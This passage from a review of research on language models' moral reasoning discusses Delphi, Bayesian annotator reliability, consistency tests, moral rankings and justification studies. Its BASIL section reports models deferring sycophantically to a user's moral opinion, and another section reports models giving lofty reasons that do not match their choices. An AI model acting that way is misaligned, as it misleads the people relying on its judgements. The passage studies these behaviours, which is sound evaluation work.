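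The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that these revealed biases as well as good judgement. Even at the error rate in the test, four million queries would produce about 290,000 wrong answers. People trying to trick the system probably asked harder questions than those in the test.

Jiang and colleagues concluded from GPT-3's low score that developers need to teach models morality explicitly, from a "moral textbook" like Delphi's. Developers of general-purpose models mostly trained them on internet text, then on instructions and human feedback. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that this training was enough for at least a certain kind of moral reasoning.

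Developers can also give moral guidance in writing. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, an AI system does part of the human raters' work by evaluating answers against written principles. A contractualist prompt like the one in Levine and colleagues' experiments is the same kind of guidance. Such principles are much easier to write than Singh's axioms, but a principle such as "avoid harm" doesn't specify whose harm counts or how much, and training settles these questions without recording the answers anywhere. A critic of Singh's program could at least find the assumption behind a verdict, whereas a critic of a language model has to infer it from the model's behaviour.

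### Annotators who disagree

Delphi's test treated one recorded judgement as the right answer for each situation. People who label the same text often disagree, and researchers have usually resolved this with a simple rule. A majority rule discards anything that only a minority noticed, while an inclusive rule accepts any label that even one annotator chose.

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, replaced these rules with a Bayesian model that estimates how reliable each annotator is. Their task was to detect which moral values a text expresses, using five categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each text, the probability that the true category is *k* is

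P(k | labels) ∝ π(k) · Π θⱼ(yⱼ | k), multiplied over the annotators j,

where π(k) is how common the category is and θⱼ(yⱼ | k) is the probability that annotator *j* gives the label yⱼ when the true category is *k*. The model estimates the annotators' reliability and the true categories together, starting from a weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong.

Suppose a fifth of texts express care. Ana marks care in 80 per cent of the texts that express it and 10 per cent of those that don't. Ben and Cal are more cautious, and each marks it in 40 per cent and 5 per cent. If Ana marks a text and the other two do not, the two products are

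- care: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.058
- no care: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.072

The probability that the text expresses care is therefore 0.44. A majority rule would have given the label "no" and an inclusive rule "yes", and neither label would have shown the uncertainty.

Skorski and Landowska applied the method to more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people, covering over 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. They compared the annotators with the language models Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

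| | Values missed when present | Values marked when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 19.4% | 16.1% |
| Human annotators | 52.7% | 10.1% |

The models missed far less than the annotators did, but raised somewhat more false alarms. Skorski and Landowska say that the models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators, but for fairness in Reddit comments, two of the three models ranked at the 43rd percentile.

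These figures depend on an estimate of the truth that the language models helped to produce. Skorski and Landowska treated each model as one more annotator alongside the humans, then scored it against the resulting estimates. Suppose a language model marks care in 90 per cent of the texts that express it and 20 per cent of those that don't. If the model agrees with Ana, the probability of care rises from 0.44 to 0.78, so the model's own label makes it more likely to be scored as correct. This matters most for the news passages, which had only about 1.3 human annotations each, so the language model often supplied one of only two labels.

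An independent expert reviewed posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and sided with the model in most cases. In one post, a Reddit user asked whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No annotator marked any moral value, but Claude marked care, fairness and authority. The check was partial because it did not include posts where the annotators found more than the model did.

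A person can detect a value without endorsing it, as when an atheist recognises an appeal to sanctity in "marriage is sacred". The annotator model assumes that every text has a true category and that disagreement between annotators comes from error. These assumptions are reasonable for "does this text appeal to loyalty?" but not for "is this act wrong?". If 70 per cent of annotators accepted eating meat and 30 per cent condemned it, the model could classify the minority as unreliable.

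### Whether probabilities of being moral follow Bayes' rule

Researchers can also use Bayes' rule to test a language model without knowing the right answers. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another in order to measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user too readily. A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that changes its answer in response is not always being sycophantic.

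One of their examples concerns Anna, who skips her friend's wedding because it is too far away. The new evidence is that she supports three children and cannot take more time off work. The test asks the model separately for

- the probability that skipping the wedding is moral
- the probability of the evidence if skipping it is moral
- the probability of the evidence if skipping it is not moral
- the probability that skipping it is moral, given the evidence

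Suppose the model's first three answers are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the fourth should be 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.14) = 0.46. If the model answers 0.7, its answer is 0.24 higher than its first three answers imply.

Atwell and colleagues ran this test on moral judgements, judgements of what is acceptable in different cultures, and forecasts of how conversations would end. Their main results pool the three tasks. When they asked the models directly for probabilities, without mentioning anyone's opinion, the typical error (root mean square) was large on a scale from 0 to 1, ranging from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.27.

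The test does not show which of the four answers is at fault. The model has to say how likely Anna is to have three children to support if she acted rightly, a strange question that many people would also answer badly. It may therefore have a sensible answer to the more natural question, whether she acted wrongly given that she has the children, and still fail. The probabilities also concern Anna's circumstances more than morality. Learning about the children changes the facts of the case, so even someone certain of one moral theory could revise the probability in the same way.

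To isolate sycophancy, Atwell and colleagues compared models' answers after a user said "I believe this is moral" with their answers after a named third person expressed the same belief. All six models compared shifted more towards the user's opinion than the third person's. The extra shift was small for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, equivalent to moving from 50 to about 52 per cent, but for Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters it was equivalent to moving from 50 to 76 per cent. Most of GPT-4o mini's total shift also occurred with the third person's opinion, so a test without that comparison would have greatly overstated its deference to users.

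Atwell and colleagues also report that sycophancy increased the error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence, and usually reduced it when the model had underreacted. This is largely arithmetic. If the right answer is 0.46, any push upwards from an estimate of 0.7 increases the error, while a small push upwards from 0.3 reduces it.

They then trained the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent answers. The model had shifted more towards a user's opinion than towards a third person's, and training cut this difference from 1.16 to 0.12 in log odds. But the shift towards a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The training had mostly taught the model to treat users like other people, partly by making it defer more to others.

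Consistency of this kind is worth having, but it is a low standard for a moral adviser, because a model could meet it while assigning a probability of 0.99 to the claim that theft is moral, provided it revised that probability perfectly.

### Moral performance and moral competence

These tests do not distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving those answers because of the morally relevant considerations. Julia Haas and colleagues draw this distinction in a 2026 article in *Nature* and call for tests that can separate the two.

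Delphi's bear example shows why a single answer cannot reveal how a model reached its verdict. A model might condemn killing a bear because the bear would suffer, or because sentences containing "killing" usually came with bad verdicts in its training data. Varying the question would help to separate these explanations. The verdict should change if a child is in danger, which is morally relevant, but not if two options are presented in a different order. Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

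Consistency alone does not make a model morally competent either. Haas and colleagues argue that a model with many users should be able to work with several sets of moral commitments rather than impose one on everybody. A test therefore has to distinguish a model that draws on several coherent views from one that has no coherent view.

### Whether a model's choices form a ranking

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) designed a test that allows for both possibilities. They start from transitivity, the principle that if *x* is at least as wrong as *y*, and *y* is at least as wrong as *z*, then *x* is at least as wrong as *z*. If an adviser judges cruelty worse than theft, theft worse than lying, and lying worse than cruelty, no ranking of the three fits its answers. It therefore cannot be choosing the lesser wrong each time, even if it defends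 each judgement eloquently.

The researchers used one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. They sorted the descriptions into six blocks by people's severity ratings. Each block had seven descriptions, which make 21 pairs, and for each pair the model had to reply "1" or "2" to indicate which was morally worse. The researchers presented every pair in both orders. Five models, six blocks and two orders gave 60 choice sets.

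A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text before it produces a word. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly instead of asking the same question many times, then applied three tests to each set.

| Test | Requirement | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, followed weakly | Every pair agrees with the ranking with probability at least 0.5 | 36 of 60 |
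| One ranking, followed decisively | Every pair agrees with the ranking with probability at least 0.9 | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | Drawing a ranking at random for each choice could produce the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

The 8 decisive sets are among the 36. A set can pass the mixture test without following any one ranking. If a model used the orders *xyz*, *yzx* and *zxy* a third of the time each, it would favour *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, each with probability two thirds. These preferences form a cycle, although each ranking is coherent. A set can also weakly follow one ranking but fail the mixture test. This would happen if a model always chose *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, but was evenly split between *x* and *z*. No mixture could produce these choices, because every ranking in it would have to put *x* above *z*.

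GPT-5.2 weakly followed one ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and accounted for six of the eight decisive sets. DeepSeek V3.2 weakly followed one ranking in 9 sets but never decisively. Each of these two models passed the mixture test in 5 sets, and Grok 4.1 Fast passed it in 3. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never passed it.

The figure of 36 is well above chance. If a coin toss decided which member of each pair was worse, only about one set in 416 would form a ranking, because just 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million possible patterns are transitive. The models' choices clearly have some structure, but it need not be moral. If the seven principles always appeared in the same order, a model that always chose the first option would produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and swapping the options in each pair would reverse it.

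Reversing the pairs changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In 8 of the 30, the choices formed a ranking in one order but not in the other. The four unchanged results came from GPT-5.2, in three of its six blocks, and DeepSeek, in one. In one of Grok's blocks, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

Some of these changes are less dramatic than Grok's. A shift from 0.51 to 0.49 on one pair can make two neighbouring principles swap places, and the comparison then counts as a change. Wasson and colleagues point out that people's moral judgements also depend on order, and leave open whether the effect is larger in models. Even so, someone asking for advice has no reason to accept an answer that changes with the order of the options.

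### A ranking made by averaging

Researchers often average a model's answers across questions before analysing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each pair's probabilities over all six blocks and both orders, the rankings of four of the five models became coherent. All four models ranked physical care first and loyalty last and passed the mixture test, including Gemini, which had failed that test in all 12 of its sets. For these four models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets.

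A small example shows how an average can create an order that was never there. Suppose a model gives these probabilities in two sets of questions:

| Judgement | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty is worse than theft | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Theft is worse than lying | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Cruelty is worse than lying | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the first set, cruelty is worse than theft, theft is worse than lying, and lying is worse than cruelty. The second set reverses all three comparisons. Yet their average gives a consistent ranking of cruelty, theft and lying.

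Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an illusion, which fairly describes what a user sees, since a user gets one answer to one question. Averaging over the two option orders is still defensible, because if a model's answers combine a stable judgement with a fixed bias toward the first option, the average may recover that judgement. Averaging over severity blocks is harder to justify because it combines judgements about different acts. The main analysis does both at once, so it cannot show how much of the apparent ranking comes from each.

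The averaged ranking may also reflect severity rather than principles. Within every block, people had rated the physical harms as more severe than the disloyal acts, so a model that responded only to severity could rank physical care first and loyalty last. This problem does not affect the transitivity tests, which require only that some ranking of the seven descriptions exist.

### What follows for inferring utilities

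The choice rule that Ben's observer used requires a utility function. No utility function can fit a cycle, because three numbers cannot each be greater than the next all the way round. The rule is also a special case of a mixture of rankings, so a set that fails the mixture test cannot have come from it. At most 13 of the 60 sets could therefore fit the rule exactly.

A computer will fit utilities to a model's judgements even when those judgements form a cycle. Suppose a model judges cruelty worse than theft, theft worse than lying and lying worse than cruelty, each with probability 0.7. The best-fitting utilities are all equal, which predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair. A researcher who looked only at the fitted numbers would conclude that the model was indifferent, even though it clearly favoured one answer to every question. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that many utility functions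 can explain the same behaviour, but no utility function explains this pattern of judgements.

Transitivity is at most a necessary condition for competence, and Wasson and colleagues claim no more for it. A program that put the descriptions in alphabetical order would produce a ranking and pass every test decisively.

Their method also limits what the results show about models in ordinary use. They measured the first piece of text a model would produce with its reasoning mode switched off, so the model could not work through the question before answering. They acknowledge that reasoning might make the choices more coherent. They could not test Anthropic's Claude, which does not provide the probabilities they needed. They collected their data between January and April 2026, and developers have since released newer models. The results are good evidence that answers from these five models, in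 this mode, do not reveal a stable moral ranking, but weak evidence about what a newer model would conclude after reasoning.

### Contradictions within one moral theory

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for inconsistency in written answers. They had three fairly small models answer as a deontologist, a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist, so that a change of theory could not explain a change of verdict. They wrote three versions of the question for each scenario and theory. With the help of AI agents and human annotators, they translated the answers into logical statements about what is obligatory, permitted or necessary, and checked each pair for contradictions.

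The proportion of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 per cent, depending on the theory and scenario. This range rests on few comparisons, since three answers make only three pairs for each model and scenario, and seven contradictions in nine pairs would be enough to give 78 per cent.

Some of the contradictions may also be defensible. Nokhiz and colleagues kept the scenario constant but varied the question to bring out slightly different moral tensions. Suppose one utilitarian answer permits a doctor to lie when the truth would cause panic, and another forbids the lie in a version of the question where the patient will find out. The two answers conflict only if the translation drops these conditions, just as Chisholm's four sentences contradicted each other only in a logic that could not represent them properly.

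### Impressive reasons and missing reasons

GenEth could justify a verdict by showing the clause and the training case that produced it. A language model justifies a verdict by generating more text, which may have little to do with how it reached the verdict. Two 2026 studies of these justifications reach opposite conclusions.

For *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. Other language models then classified the answers by Kohlberg's six stages of moral development.

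| Kind of reason | Language models | Typical human figures |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment and self-interest (stages 1 and 2) | 1% | 15% |
| Social expectations and rules (stages 3 and 4) | 13% | 65% |
| Abstract principles (stages 5 and 6) | 86% | 20% |

Model size made little difference. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged stage 5.17, and the highest average was stage 6. Telling the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher had no statistically significant effect. Kasat and colleagues call the pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to sound like mature moral thinkers without the development that people normally go through first.

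That explanation is possible, but the stages cannot establish it. Models do not develop as children do, so there is no reason to expect them to pass through the stages in order. A person who had read a lot of philosophy might also write mostly about principles. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may be circular, because the highest stages describe the kind of answer developers train models to give. The models used as judges had similar training and may favor the same style.

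They also treat the models' consistency as a sign of rigidity, since each model scored at nearly the same stage on every dilemma. But a stage describes the type of reason, not its content. Answers about the right to life and the duty to keep promises can both be at stage 5, and someone who applied principles to every dilemma would also score at nearly the same stage each time.

Their more troubling finding is that a few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, regularly gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage, although reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated overall. The mismatch was smallest in the largest models trained for reasoning. How serious the mismatch is depends on how one assigns a stage to a choice, which is difficult because Kohlberg's scheme classifies reasons, and people can make the same choice for different reasons. For example,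 a man could steal the drug out of respect for life or because he wants his wife to cook for him.

Zhu and Lazar defend the models against a different charge, that their moral reasoning is weak. The apparent evidence came from MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. Leading models' essays had covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of this material. Zhu and Lazar instead gave models the philosophers' task of writing the list.

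| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's essay | Covered by its list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

A good essay selects what matters most, so leaving out a point does not show that the writer was unaware of it. No one had the philosophers write essays under the same conditions either, and Zhu and Lazar rightly say that without this comparison nobody knows whether 60 per cent is a poor score.

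The lists are weaker evidence of good judgement, because a long list can cover most relevant points without giving any of them the right weight. Llama 3.2, with only 3 billion parameters, came within 8 percentage points of the best model, which suggests that the task is easy or that many of the points are generic.

The models' lists also contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers', 5,748 against 2,542, in 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers. But 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, a category that in Zhu and Lazar's labelling includes advice such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers had slightly more unique points on consequences, harms and benefits, 917 against 878.

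Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' points were too specific to be fair. MoReBench's own instructions require each point to be one that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 proposed more general wording for points that it found broke this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. After 44 per cent of the points were rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

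Some of that rise was inevitable, because a general criterion is easier to meet than a specific one. If "explains why the nurse's promise outweighs the family's wishes" becomes "considers the nurse's promise", an essay can pass by mentioning the promise, even if it misjudges the promise's importance. The two models that rewrote the criteria were also among the 13 they helped to score, but all 13 gained by a similar amount. After the change, Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. These scores are too close to show which model reasons better, though the test may still measure something both can do.

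The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Kasat and colleagues give good reason not to treat elevated language as evidence of competence. Zhu and Lazar make a good case that a model shouldn't be judged incompetent because its essay is incomplete. Models can evidently produce most of the considerations that a philosopher would raise, but Zhu and Lazar say that their results do not settle whether those considerations determine the models' verdicts.

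Kasat and colleagues suggest testing this with dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer supports the wrong action, but someone would first have to decide which action is wrong. A less contentious method is to change a fact that the model gives as its reason. If a model forbids killing the bear on the ground that nobody is in danger, putting a child in danger should change its verdict, or at least its reason.
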